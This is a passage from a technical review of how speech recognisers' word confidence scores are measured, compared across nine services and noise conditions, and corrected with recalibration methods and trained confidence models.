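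Giving every word a score of 0.914 also produces the right total and perfect calibration, but identical scores are no help in finding errors. The NCE of exactly 0 and the AUC of 0.50 both reflect this. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in language models, reports AUC alongside ECE for the same reason.

Recalibration in practice can produce a similar pattern. When Huo and colleagues adjusted Whisper's token scores for speech in heavy noise, the ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.036 and the NCE tripled, but a measure of discrimination barely changed. A higher NCE therefore does not prove that scores distinguish errors from correct words any better. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) calibrate all scores before computing NCE, so their NCE figures do not show how well the original scores would do.

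### Why rare errors make scores look good

AUC compares right words with wrong ones in pairs, so it does not depend on how common errors are, but precision, the share of marked words that are wrong, does. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of wrong words and also marks 10% of right ones. In a 1,000-word transcript with 100 errors, it marks 80 wrong words and 90 right ones, a precision of 0.47. With only 20 errors, it marks 16 wrong words and 98 right ones, and precision drops to 0.14. The AUC could be the same in both cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that people misread such results because leaving 90% of right words unmarked sounds excellent. When right words vastly outnumber errors, the other 10% can still far outnumber the errors caught.

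Precision and recall depend on which class is treated as "positive", meaning the thing to be found, and many researchers choose correct words. A precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall, and the area under it is a common summary. For scores that contain no information, this area is roughly the share of positives. In the 1,000-word example, random scores would get about 0.91 if correct words are the positives and 0.09 if errors are.

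Aggarwal and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.992 for Whisper's softmax scores on clean audiobooks when correct words are the positives, and 0.204 when errors are. For one of Laptev and Ginsburg's recognisers, the figures were 0.994 and 0.146. Random scores would do far worse than 0.204 with so few errors, but that figure still gives a much more realistic idea than 0.992 of how hard the errors are to find.

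The F1 score has the same weakness, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. In the 1,000-word example, marking the low-scoring words gives an F1 of 0.54 when errors are the positive class. When correct words are the positive class, the F1 is 0.953, slightly below the 0.955 from marking nothing. A test of error detection should therefore treat errors as the positive class. Kuhn and colleagues did so, as did *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of error detection in machine translation.

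McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the area under the precision-recall curve can give too much weight to improvements in groups where positives are more common, so it is not better than AUC for every purpose. When errors are the positives, the area might rise because scores have improved on noisy recordings, even if they are no better on clear ones. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting AUC and giving separate results for each type of recording.

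Calibration also looks good when errors are rare. If a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong and gives every word a score of 1, its ECE is only 0.02, though the scores contain no information. With NIST's replacement value, its NCE is about −2.3.

Laptev and Ginsburg object that NCE favours overconfident methods when the WER is low. When almost every word is correct, scores close to 1 do well on almost every word, whereas scores that spread correct words over much of the range, as their entropy scores do, get a low NCE. That low NCE is fair if people will read the scores as probabilities, but it matters little if they will only apply a threshold to the scores to mark words.

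### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Precision and recall depend on the threshold. Trying many thresholds on the test transcripts and reporting the best result makes the confidence scores look better than they are, because the best threshold partly fits chance features of those transcripts.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this effect in medicine in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They had data on 44,503 people, of whom 10% had major depression, which is similar to the share of words that are wrong in many transcripts. They repeatedly drew small samples, chose the best cut-off in each and compared its accuracy with the true value for the whole group. This overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points with samples of 100 people and 1.8 points with samples of 1,000.

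Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest F1 separately for each three-minute transcript, so their precision and recall figures are probably too high. They point out that nobody correcting a new transcript knows its best threshold. For Whisper, the best threshold averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single fixed threshold would often be far from the best one. Even the favourable thresholds gave only moderate results, which strengthens their conclusion that the scores are poor at finding errors.

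A fair test uses one set of recordings to choose the threshold and another, preferably with different speakers, to measure precision and recall. Laptev and Ginsburg did this when they tested whether scores could detect words that a recogniser had invented from pure noise. They used audiobooks to find the threshold that marked about 5% of correct words, then applied it to the noise recordings.

### Checking a published claim

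These questions help in judging a claim about confidence scores:

- Do the test recordings resemble the speech on which people will use the scores, and how many wrong words do they contain? Results based on 20 errors are little more than anecdotes.
- How did the testers normalise and align the texts, and did anyone look at a sample of the high-scoring "errors"?
- How many deletions did they leave out?
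- Does the claim concern calibration or discrimination, and is there a figure for each?
- Did the testers recalibrate the scores before measuring them?
- Are errors the positive class in the precision, recall and F1 figures? A precision-recall area of 0.99 usually means that they are not.
- Did the threshold come from separate recordings?
- How would a constant score do on the same test?

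## How well unadjusted scores separate right words from wrong ones

A program that uses a recogniser's unadjusted scores to mark words as likely errors will typically miss about half of the errors in a transcript, and about half of the words it marks will be correct. That is far better than marking words at random. Researchers disagree about whether it is good enough to be useful and how much better such scores could get.

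### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

Kuhn and colleagues transcribed their 90 three-minute English recordings with Whisper and eight commercial services, using the most accurate settings of each. The 810 transcripts contained 386,859 words with a score. The table lists the recognisers by AUC. The third column is 1 minus the average score, which is the share of words that should be wrong if the scores are calibrated.

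| Recogniser | WER | Errors implied by scores | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| IBM | 15% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Whisper | 8% | 6% | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
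| AssemblyAI | 6% | 8% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 2% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Google | 24% | 6% | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Suppose a 1,000-word transcript contains 80 wrong words. A program with Amazon's precision and recall would mark about 86 words, catching 45 of the errors and missing the other 35. Marking 86 words at random would catch about seven errors.

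Precision looks similar for all nine recognisers, ranging from 0.41 to 0.55, but their error rates differ. Speechmatics reached 0.49 with a WER of 5%, so its marks were roughly ten times as precise as random ones. Google's marks were only about twice as precise as random ones because its error rate was much higher.

The researchers say the results are moderate because most words get high scores and the scores of right and wrong words largely overlap. A low threshold therefore misses most errors, while a high one marks many correct words.

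These figures are also the best case, because they use thresholds chosen in hindsight for each transcript. The best threshold averaged 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google, so a value that suits one service can be useless for another. The best threshold also varied between recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for IBM and 0.16 for AssemblyAI. All the recordings came from one dataset with fairly good audio, and Kuhn and colleagues expect more variation in everyday use.

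### Average scores against error rates

Google's scores imply that 6% of its words were wrong, but its WER was 24%. Dropped words probably explain only part of this gap, because all nine recognisers together dropped only 7,489 words, and Google would have had to drop nearly all of those to account for the whole gap. Its scores were almost certainly too high. SpeechText.AI, the other recogniser with an AUC below 0.7, had the second-largest gap, between an implied error rate of 2% and a WER of 13%.

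AssemblyAI's scores were, if anything, slightly too low, implying more errors than it made. Yet it had the lowest recall and F1 of all nine services. Anyone judging the services by their average scores alone would therefore overrate how well AssemblyAI marks errors.

Deepgram tells customers to expect an average score of around 0.95 if 95% of their words are right. In this test its scores averaged 0.94 with a WER of 12%. Those figures would be consistent only if about half of Deepgram's errors were dropped words, which get no score, but across all nine recognisers the share was roughly a fifth. The test doesn't support the company's claim that its scores are calibrated, but it doesn't refute it either, because the company may have changed its models since and some of the errors may be harmless. Kuhn and colleagues removed capitals and punctuation and expanded contractions, but they don't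 mention converting numbers, so "25" for "twenty-five" may have counted as a mistake.

Scores tracked errors more closely in whole transcripts than in single words. For each recogniser, the researchers ranked the recordings by WER and by average score. The correlation between the two rankings, which would be −1 if they were exact opposites, ranged from −0.42 for AssemblyAI to −0.88 for IBM. The correlation between a word's score and whether the word was right was weaker, from 0.27 for AssemblyAI to 0.54 for Deepgram. Even Deepgram's scores account for about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation between right and wrong words.

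The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable, but it makes sense that whole transcripts are easier to rank than single words, because averaging over several hundred words cancels out much of the randomness in individual scores. Amazon and Rev AI were best at ranking words, while IBM and Deepgram were best at ranking recordings.

### What noise does to Whisper's scores

Huo and colleagues tested how Whisper's scores change as noise increases. They used a medium-sized English version of the model and 400 short sentences from a hearing test. They mixed each sentence with artificial noise that had the frequencies and rhythm of speech but no words, at 29 levels from +10 to −18 decibels (dB). At 0 dB, speech and noise are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They scored tokens, not whole words.

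Whisper's WER began to climb steeply below 0 dB, but its ECE stayed around 0.04 down to −5 dB, so over a range of moderate noise its scores fell roughly as much as its accuracy did. The ECE rose to 0.11 between −10 and −15 dB and to 0.24 at the noisiest levels.

The scores were never very good at separating right tokens from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the equal error rate, found by setting the threshold so that the share of wrong tokens left unmarked equals the share of right tokens marked. That share was about 25% even in mild noise. If 100 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, this threshold marks 75 of them along with 225 correct ones, a precision of 0.25. In heavy noise, from −5 to −18 dB, the equal error rate averaged 28.8%, so noise worsened calibration much more than discrimination.

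Huo and colleagues call a token overconfident if it is wrong but scores at least 0.7. In heavy noise, 11.1% of all tokens were overconfident. In mild noise, when calibration was good, 5% still were, so even a well-calibrated recogniser can leave an editor with many errors that score above any reasonable threshold.

The test probably understates the problem in real noise. The researchers removed obviously invented transcripts before analysing the scores, and their artificial noise was fairly uniform, unlike the noise in a street or a busy ward.

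### A correction for noisy speech

The same researchers then tried to correct the overconfident scores without changing the transcripts. They used a selective form of temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. For example, dividing raw scores of 5, 3 and 1 by a temperature of 2 lowers the top token's probability from 0.87 to 0.67.

It works in two steps:

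1. A small neural network estimates whether each token is overconfident. Its inputs include the token itself, its position, its softmax probability, the gap to the runner-up, the entropy and a summary of the first three seconds of audio.
2. A second network chooses a temperature above 1 for each token that the first one flags. All other tokens keep their original scores.

The researchers trained both networks together on audiobook recordings with the same kind of noise, between −5 and −18 dB. The correction cut the ECE to 0.036 in that range and lowered the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%. The equal error rate fell only slightly, from 28.8% to 27.8%.

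Lowering only some scores could have improved the ranking a lot. But only about 30% of the tokens the first network flagged were overconfident, so the method probably lowered the scores of many correct tokens along with the wrong ones. Choosing a temperature for each token also added little, since a simpler version with one temperature per sentence reached an ECE of 0.040.

The results at individual noise levels are less encouraging than the average:

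| Noise level | ECE before | ECE after | Overconfident tokens before | Overconfident tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 0.041 | 0.034 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 0.036 | 0.046 | 5.0% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 0.076 | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 0.052 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 0.061 | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 0.135 | 22.4% | 10.2% |

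Between −5 and 0 dB, the method doubled the ECE and lowered the NCE from 0.22 to 0.16, although Huo and colleagues write that it may cause "mild degradation" in moderate noise. Moderate noise probably matters more in practice, because few people transcribe recordings in which the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Anyone using this correction would need to test it on their own recordings first, and perhaps apply it only to the noisiest ones.

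### Comparing two transcripts instead

Another way to find doubtful words is to transcribe the audio twice, using a different model or altered audio the second time, and mark where the transcripts differ. This could in principle catch errors that the first recogniser scored highly, because the second transcript may not contain the same mistakes. Unlike a score, it also gives the editor an alternative word.

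In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea while building a system of that name to transcribe Russian lectures and interviews. Whisper produced the main transcript. They compared it with the output of Wav2Vec2, a smaller recogniser the system already ran to find the stretches with speech, and with a second Whisper transcript of the same audio slowed down by a third. They also tried combinations that marked a word if its Whisper score was low or the transcripts disagreed.

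None of these methods reliably beat Whisper's own token scores. The 5% of words with the lowest scores included 35% of the wrong words, not counting words missing from the transcript. If 8% of the words were wrong, which is plausible given the system's WER of about 9%, then 56% of the marked words were errors, close to the precision Kuhn and colleagues found.

The test used only seven recordings of 20 to 40 minutes, and the researchers attribute the lack of a clearly better method to this small sample. Disagreement between models may prove better on more data. For now, there is little reason to produce a second transcript only to find doubtful words, but a system that already produces one can use it for this purpose.

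### Accents, children, impaired speech and smaller languages

These averages could hide large differences between speakers. If a recogniser gives lower scores to the correct words of people with a certain accent, a fixed threshold will mark too many of their words. If it gives high scores to their wrong words, the threshold will miss more errors. Deepgram warns of the second problem but gives no figures.

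Tests of transcript scores by accent or dialect seem to be very rare. The closest evidence comes from speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that unfamiliar accents worsen calibration in that task far more than they worsen discrimination. Noise had the same effect on Whisper, so a similar pattern with accents is plausible in transcription, but verification scores measure something different and can't confirm it.

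Liang, Ballier and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper on about ten minutes of speech in each of 20 languages. Whisper's training data ranged from 21 hours for Basque to 13,344 for German. Languages with less training data had lower average token probabilities and higher error rates. The scores therefore moved in the right direction, but the researchers did not test whether they fell far enough, or whether they still distinguished wrong words from right ones.

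They also excluded languages with a WER above 60% and those not written in the Latin alphabet, because in early trials Whisper often wrote such languages in the wrong script. These results therefore don't cover confident transcripts in the wrong language or script, which may be the most misleading kind.

Ballier, Burin and colleagues (2024) compared scores with accuracy in *Probing Whisper Predictions for French, English and Persian Transcriptions*. The calibration curves differed between the three languages, and the English curve was closest to the ideal. The paper calls the French and Persian scores overconfident, but it plots accuracy against probability and places these curves above the diagonal, which would mean that the scores were too low. The recordings also differed, since the French and English ones were conversations and the Persian ones were sentences read aloud.

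They compared two women from Tehran who read the same 120 sentences. Whisper got about 95% of the tokens right for one and 55% for the other, and the calibration curves also differed. Two speakers are far too few to explain the difference, but they show that a result reported for Persian may not hold for another speaker of the language.

Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transcribing Children's Speech* that there is little research on children's speech. They cite one earlier study in which token probabilities worked well for finding errors in Wav2Vec2's output. But they doubt that such scores also work on noisy and highly variable recordings, and they instead chose reliable transcripts by comparing them with the text the children were asked to read.

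*Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (2023) compares scores for individual speech sounds in native and non-native children. The averages were similar for most sounds, for example 97.1 and 96.7 out of 100 for "b". If the recogniser makes more mistakes with non-native children, similar averages would mean that it is more overconfident for them.

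Hernandez and colleagues warn that entropy-based scores for impaired speech may not be well calibrated across conditions. Their main dataset consisted largely of people with mild to moderate Parkinson's disease reading set commands, so it provides little evidence of how the scores perform on severely impaired or spontaneous speech.

Even a good test could be hard to interpret, because some groups' recordings are harder than others'. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) shows this in language models that answer written questions. The models' confidence scores ranked answers less well in African languages than in English. The gap nearly vanished when the researchers compared the African-language answers with answers to a harder set of English questions, chosen so that accuracy was equal. Most of the gap remained when they compared questions of equal difficulty in English. They recommend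 reporting both the raw gap and an adjusted one.

The same advice would suit speech recognition. Someone choosing a recogniser for a particular group of speakers needs the raw result, because they will get the scores as they are. A researcher who wants to know why that group's scores are worse also needs to check whether noise or poor microphones explain the difference.

### A fundamental limit or an untrained score?

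Kuhn and colleagues conclude that current scores are "insufficient for automated error detection". They suspect a fundamental problem, because recognisers have become much more accurate while their scores remain unreliable. The AUC values they found are similar to those in an earlier study of recognisers with separate acoustic and language models. They also cite research suggesting that neural networks may inherently tend to give high confidence scores on unfamiliar data.

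The comparison with older systems is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the earlier study used different recordings. Also, as recognisers improve, the easy errors disappear first, and those that remain are more likely to be plausible words that fit the sound. An unchanged AUC on these harder errors could mean that the scores have improved.

Huo and colleagues find the weak discrimination unsurprising because Whisper was trained to predict text, not to tell its right tokens from its wrong ones. If they are right, better use of the same network should help. Oneață and colleagues found some support for this on recordings of TED talks, where the usual product of token probabilities had an AUC of 0.80. They raised it to 0.855 by using entropy with a fitted temperature and averaging the probabilities from 64 runs in which they randomly switched off parts of the network. The transcripts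 stayed the same, so the gain came from the scoring. The gain is useful, but 64 runs per recording take a lot of computation, and the result is still no better than the best services in the nine-system comparison.

There must be some limit to how well scores can separate right words from wrong ones. If a recording fits "did" and "didn't" equally well, even a perfect score can only be about 0.5, whichever word the recogniser writes. No one has measured how many errors are of this kind. The nine recognisers ranged widely, from 0.68 to 0.87 on the same audio, which suggests that the weaker scores, at least, could be much better, although each recogniser made different errors.

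Part of the disagreement is about what counts as good enough. Bondarenko and colleagues call marking 5% of words to catch 35% of errors "very practical", while Kuhn and colleagues consider similar precision inadequate, partly because their marks did not help people correct transcripts. Both can be right, depending on how the transcript will be used. A short list of likely errors can help an editor who has no time to check a whole lecture, but someone who needs a reliable transcript still has to check the unmarked words.

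The evidence so far suggests that scores can be improved, though none of the methods tested here improved the ranking by much. A stronger test is to train a separate model to judge each word and compare its scores with softmax scores, as Aggarwal et al. and Jia and Van hamme did.

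## How to correct the scores: recalibration and trained confidence models

Two kinds of correction can improve a recogniser's scores without changing its transcripts. Recalibration replaces each score with a more realistic one, using a formula or table fitted on speech that has reference transcripts. A confidence model learns to predict whether each word is right, usually from information not reflected in the word's score. Recalibration takes little effort and can make the scores match the actual accuracy, but finding more of the errors requires extra information.

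### Temperature scaling

The simplest recalibration method is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by the same fitted number, called the temperature, unlike the selective version that Huo and colleagues used in noise. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the top token has a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94. With a temperature of 2, the raw scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.4, 1.6 and 1, and the top probability drops to 0.74. The tokens keep their order, so the transcript stays the same, provided that the program applies the temperature after it has chosen the words.

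Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed this to correct overconfidence. They chose the temperature that gave the lowest average penalty, −ln p for the correct answer, on examples the network had not trained on. For a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, the ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 fitted numbers instead of one, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance features of the small set of examples used to choose those numbers.

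In speech, the "correct token" is hard to define once the transcript contains a mistake, so Oneață and colleagues fitted the temperature to words. They chose the temperature and two other numbers that turn a word's combined token score into a probability, so that the probabilities matched the "right" and "wrong" labels as closely as possible.

Their results on TED talks show that a temperature can also improve the ranking of words. It raised the AUC of the entropy score from 0.78 to 0.835, most of the way to the 0.855 they reached by adding 64 runs of the network. The AUC of the product of token probabilities rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

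Temperature scaling can change the ranking because it acts on all the tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose one chosen token has a probability of 0.90 and a single alternative at 0.10, while another has 0.92 and eight alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the first drops to 0.75 and the second to 0.55, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling requires access to the token probabilities.

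### Recalibrating a finished word score

Customers of a commercial service usually get only one number per word, but they can still use a version of temperature scaling. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this version for the confidence that language models state in their answers. It converts the score c to log-odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), divides by the temperature and converts the result back to a score. In the example above, the top score becomes 0.79 instead of 0.74, because the score alone doesn't show that two other tokens were competing. Platt scaling, a related method, multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all the scores up or down.

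Histogram binning, which needs no formula, sorts the words into bins by score and replaces each word's score with the share of words in its bin that were right. If 96% of the words scored between 0.95 and 1 were right, each of them gets a new score of 0.96.

Isotonic regression also replaces scores with observed accuracies, but it finds the bin edges from the data and never lowers the corrected score as the original score rises. Suppose three equally large groups of words have scores around 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and accuracies of 85%, 81% and 93%. The second group has a higher score than the first but a lower accuracy, so the method merges the two and gives both their average accuracy, 0.83. The third group gets 0.93.

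Each of these methods uses a single map from old word scores to new ones. As in the 1,000-word example, a map that always increases keeps the words in the same order, so it improves estimates of how many errors a transcript contains but does not help find more errors. Good recalibration also makes thresholds meaningful, so that checking every word below 0.80 means checking the words with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

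In *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020) fitted an increasing function made of straight line segments to softmax word scores, which adjusted the scores without changing how the words ranked by confidence. On clean audiobooks, this raised the NCE from −0.18, worse than giving every word the same score, to 0.27.

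A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that the original scores were good. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested four recalibration methods outside speech. When the fitting and test data came from the same random mix, all four methods brought the ECE close to zero for almost every score, including the least informative ones.

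The rule about ranking has some small exceptions. Isotonic regression creates ties, as in the merged groups above, and these can shift the AUC slightly. Histogram binning can reverse two bins if the higher-scoring one contains more errors. Fitting separate maps for, say, phone calls and studio recordings can improve the ranking across the whole collection by lowering the scores of all the phone calls, but it won't help an editor who is working on a single call.

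### What each approach gains on the same speech

Wang and colleagues compared several corrections on about 56 hours of medical dictation. The scores covered punctuation and capital letters as well as words.

| Scores | ECE | NCE | AUC | Precision-recall area for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, unadjusted | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Lookup table from old score to new | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
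| Temperature of 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| Trained confidence model | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The lookup table cut the calibration error by a third but did not detect any more transcript errors. Temperature scaling doubled the area under the precision-recall curve, and the confidence model doubled it again.

The researchers had about 4,000 hours of transcribed dictation to train the confidence model on, which was a big advantage. The raw scores were also unusually poor, which left a lot of room for improvement. But Wang and colleagues write that even with the trained scores, it remains difficult to choose a threshold for finding wrong words.

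### How a confidence model learns

Training a confidence model takes four steps:

1. The recogniser transcribes recordings that have reference transcripts, and a program saves the inputs for the confidence model.
2. The program labels each token or word by aligning the two texts, as in a test of the scores, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The confidence model turns the inputs for each token or word into a score c between 0 and 1.
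4. Training adjusts the confidence model to reduce the binary cross-entropy, which is a penalty of −ln c for a right word and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The recogniser itself stays as it is.

A score of 0.9 carries a penalty of 0.11 if the word is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. If 90% of the words in a group are right, 0.9 is the single score that gives the group the lowest average penalty. Training to reduce the penalty therefore favors calibrated scores, and it also favors using the inputs to separate right words from wrong ones.

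Designers have tried many inputs:

- the softmax probability of the chosen token
- the probabilities of its strongest rivals
- hidden states, the long lists of numbers that the network computes just before the raw scores
- audio features, the network's representation of the sound around the word
- other candidate transcripts from the beam search, since a word that appears in most of them is more likely to be right.

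Much of the later work on end-to-end recognisers builds on the confidence model of Li, Qiu and colleagues. The model took as input the recogniser's hidden state, a summary of the relevant audio and the token itself, and it made the recogniser only 0.4% larger. They trained it on the same recordings as the recogniser, which makes unusually few mistakes on them, so the model had few errors to learn from. They therefore blanked out parts of the audio to cause more errors and used the eight best candidate transcripts of each recording.

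After recalibration with the same kind of map, the trained scores had an NCE of 0.35 on clean audiobooks, compared with 0.27 for softmax. On harder audiobooks, the trained scores had an NCE of 0.27 and softmax had 0.20. Before recalibration, however, the trained scores were worse than softmax on the harder audiobooks (0.04 compared with 0.14), so a confidence model may need recalibrating too.

That model learned from token labels, which can mark tokens as errors in a correctly recognised word if the recogniser and the reference split the word into different tokens. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Word-Level Confidence For Subword End-to-End ASR*, aligned whole words instead and trained the model to give one score per word. Its inputs were the four highest token probabilities at each step, the hidden states and the audio.

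They tested several versions on about 14,000 Google voice searches:

| Scores | AUC | Precision-recall area for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.873 | 0.280 |
| Model trained on token labels | 0.885 | 0.329 |
| Model trained on word labels | 0.928 | 0.466 |
| The same, with eight candidate transcripts | 0.941 | 0.508 |

The new labels came with a new design that could use the other tokens and the audio, so the labels may not explain all of the jump in the third row. When Wang and colleagues removed the part of their model that combines information from neighbouring tokens, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.84, which also suggests that context matters.

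On synthetic speech full of rare place names, Qiu and colleagues' best model raised the AUC only from 0.88 to 0.91. Users most want warnings about rare names, so such models may help less with material such as drug names than the results for everyday searches suggest.

### Retraining Whisper to judge transcripts

Aggarwal and colleagues retrained a copy of the speech recogniser Whisper to take a recording and a finished transcript and output a confidence score for each word. Nobody has to choose the inputs by hand, because the network can use whatever it learned about speech during its original training.

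The researchers retrained it on about 1,700 hours of Common Voice and tested it on nine datasets. On clean audiobooks from LibriSpeech, the AUC rose from 0.78 with Whisper's softmax scores to 0.92. The area under the precision-recall curve for errors rose from 0.20 to 0.64, which means that, averaged over all levels of recall, 64% of marked words would be wrong instead of 20%. This is the largest improvement on Whisper's own scores among the methods covered here, even though Common Voice contains a different kind of recording.

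The gain was much smaller on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, where the AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. The speakers' accents may be part of the reason. Another possibility is that the reference transcripts come from an edited record, which leaves out some of what the speakers said. Correctly transcribed words that are missing from the record would then count as errors, and a confidence model can't predict those from the audio.

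The smallest version of Whisper has about 39 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the large one has about 1.5 billion. The retrained small version did about as well as a conventional confidence model of similar size on Common Voice and better on the other eight datasets. The large version did better still on all nine, but it requires a second big network in memory and another pass over every recording. That pass should take less time than transcription, because the network doesn't have to produce the text one token at a time. The large version could still be too slow for live captions or too big for a phone. In those cases, a small confidence model that reuses the recogniser's own calculations is more practical.

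The scoring model needs only audio and text, so it can score transcripts from any recogniser. Customers of commercial services could therefore use it, since they have the recording and the transcript even though they can't see inside the recogniser. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested it on the output of another company's recogniser, using LibriSpeech's harder audiobooks. That is only one set of read speech, so customers would need to repeat the test on their own recordings.

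### Using only scores and ranks from the beam search

Jia and Van hamme went to the other extreme. Most confidence models depend on the hidden states of one particular recogniser, so a change of recogniser means a new design. Theirs needs only five numbers for each word:

- the sum of its token scores
- the worst rank of any of its tokens
- the total score of the text before it
- the total score of the text after it
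- the number of tokens in the word.

The model has about 400 parameters, while the confidence models it was compared with have 70,000 to 7.4 million. It trains in a few minutes on an ordinary graphics card and adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of processing time per recording.

On clean audiobooks, it made the scores better estimates of accuracy, lowering the word-level ECE from 1.67% to 0.35% and the MCE from 17.9% to 8.2%. But it also made them worse at identifying errors. The AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.899, so the share of pairs in which a wrong word outscores a right one rose from about 7% to 10%.

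The same trade-off appears in several of their other tests. "Before" means the recogniser's softmax scores, and "after" the confidence model's.

| Speech | ECE before | ECE after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 1.67% | 0.35% | 0.931 | 0.899 |
| Audiobooks with noise and various microphones | 2.54% | 0.64% | 0.926 | 0.891 |
| Dutch speech from Flanders | 5.31% | 0.95% | 0.840 | 0.825 |
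| Dinner-party conversation | 10.79% | 3.42% | 0.828 | 0.829 |

With a transducer, the AUC dropped from 0.91 to 0.77, so the method does not suit every recogniser equally well.

Jia and Van hamme argue that the trade-off is worthwhile for applications that use a threshold. This is true for a user who picks a probability threshold, such as 0.90, without testing it. In most of these tests, though, the original softmax scores would work better for a user who chooses the threshold by testing on labelled recordings.

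The researchers also did not test isotonic regression, an obvious competitor. They left out temperature scaling because a single temperature can't fix scores that are too high for some words and too low for others. Isotonic regression can, as long as the two problems occur at different scores. It might have achieved a similar ECE on the audiobooks while keeping the AUC near 0.93.

The softmax scores in this test already had a slightly higher AUC on clean audiobooks than Aggarwal and colleagues' retrained Whisper. The two figures are not directly comparable because the recognisers made different errors, but the gain from a confidence model depends on how good the original scores are. Kuhn and colleagues conclude from their review that several techniques improve confidence scores, but none has proved better than the others.

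### When the speech changes

Every correction is fitted to the relationship between scores and errors in particular recordings. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the speech used for fitting and the speech used later are of the same kind. A correction fitted on clear dictation may raise a score of 0.95 to 0.97 because 97% of the words with that score were right. In a noisy ward, where perhaps 85% of the words scored 0.95 are right, the same correction makes the overconfidence worse.

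Jia and Van hamme measured the effect of such a domain shift by testing an audiobook-trained recogniser on American speakers from Common Voice, where its WER was 45.8%.

| Scores on Common Voice | ECE | NCE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 23.8% | −0.49 | 0.79 |
| Confidence model trained on audiobooks | 18.6% | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| Confidence model trained on Common Voice | 2.3% | 0.41 | 0.89 |

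The model trained on audiobooks removed only about a fifth of the calibration error. Its NCE was still negative, so giving every word the average accuracy as its score would have been more informative. Training on 20,000 recordings from Common Voice removed nearly all the error and, unlike in most of the earlier tests, also improved the ranking. The recogniser stayed the same. Common Voice recordings last a few seconds each, so the training set was probably around 20 hours of speech.

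The damage seems to grow with the difference between the training speech and the test speech. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) followed up on the first confidence model in *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*. They trained on audiobooks and tested on TED talks and phone calls, measuring the equal error rate, as in Huo and colleagues' noise tests. The confidence model lowered it from 21.6% to 16.4% on clean audiobooks and from 24.1% to 18.3% on TED talks, but only from 20.2% to 18.6% on phone calls.

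The researchers then improved the confidence model without any human transcripts of the new speech. They had the recogniser transcribe the new recordings and treated the result as correct. They then blanked out parts of the audio, had the recogniser transcribe it again, and labelled any differences from the first transcript as mistakes. They also gave the confidence model word predictions from a language model trained on text of the same kind as the new speech. The equal error rate fell to 16.1% on TED talks and 14.8% on phone calls.

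This worked on the phone calls even though many of the labels must have been wrong, since the recogniser's WER there was 28%. The researchers warn that it may fail if the first transcripts are too poor. Some human transcripts are still needed to check whether the corrected scores are any good.

### Choosing a correction

The choice depends mainly on how much of the recogniser is accessible and how much matching speech has a reference transcript.

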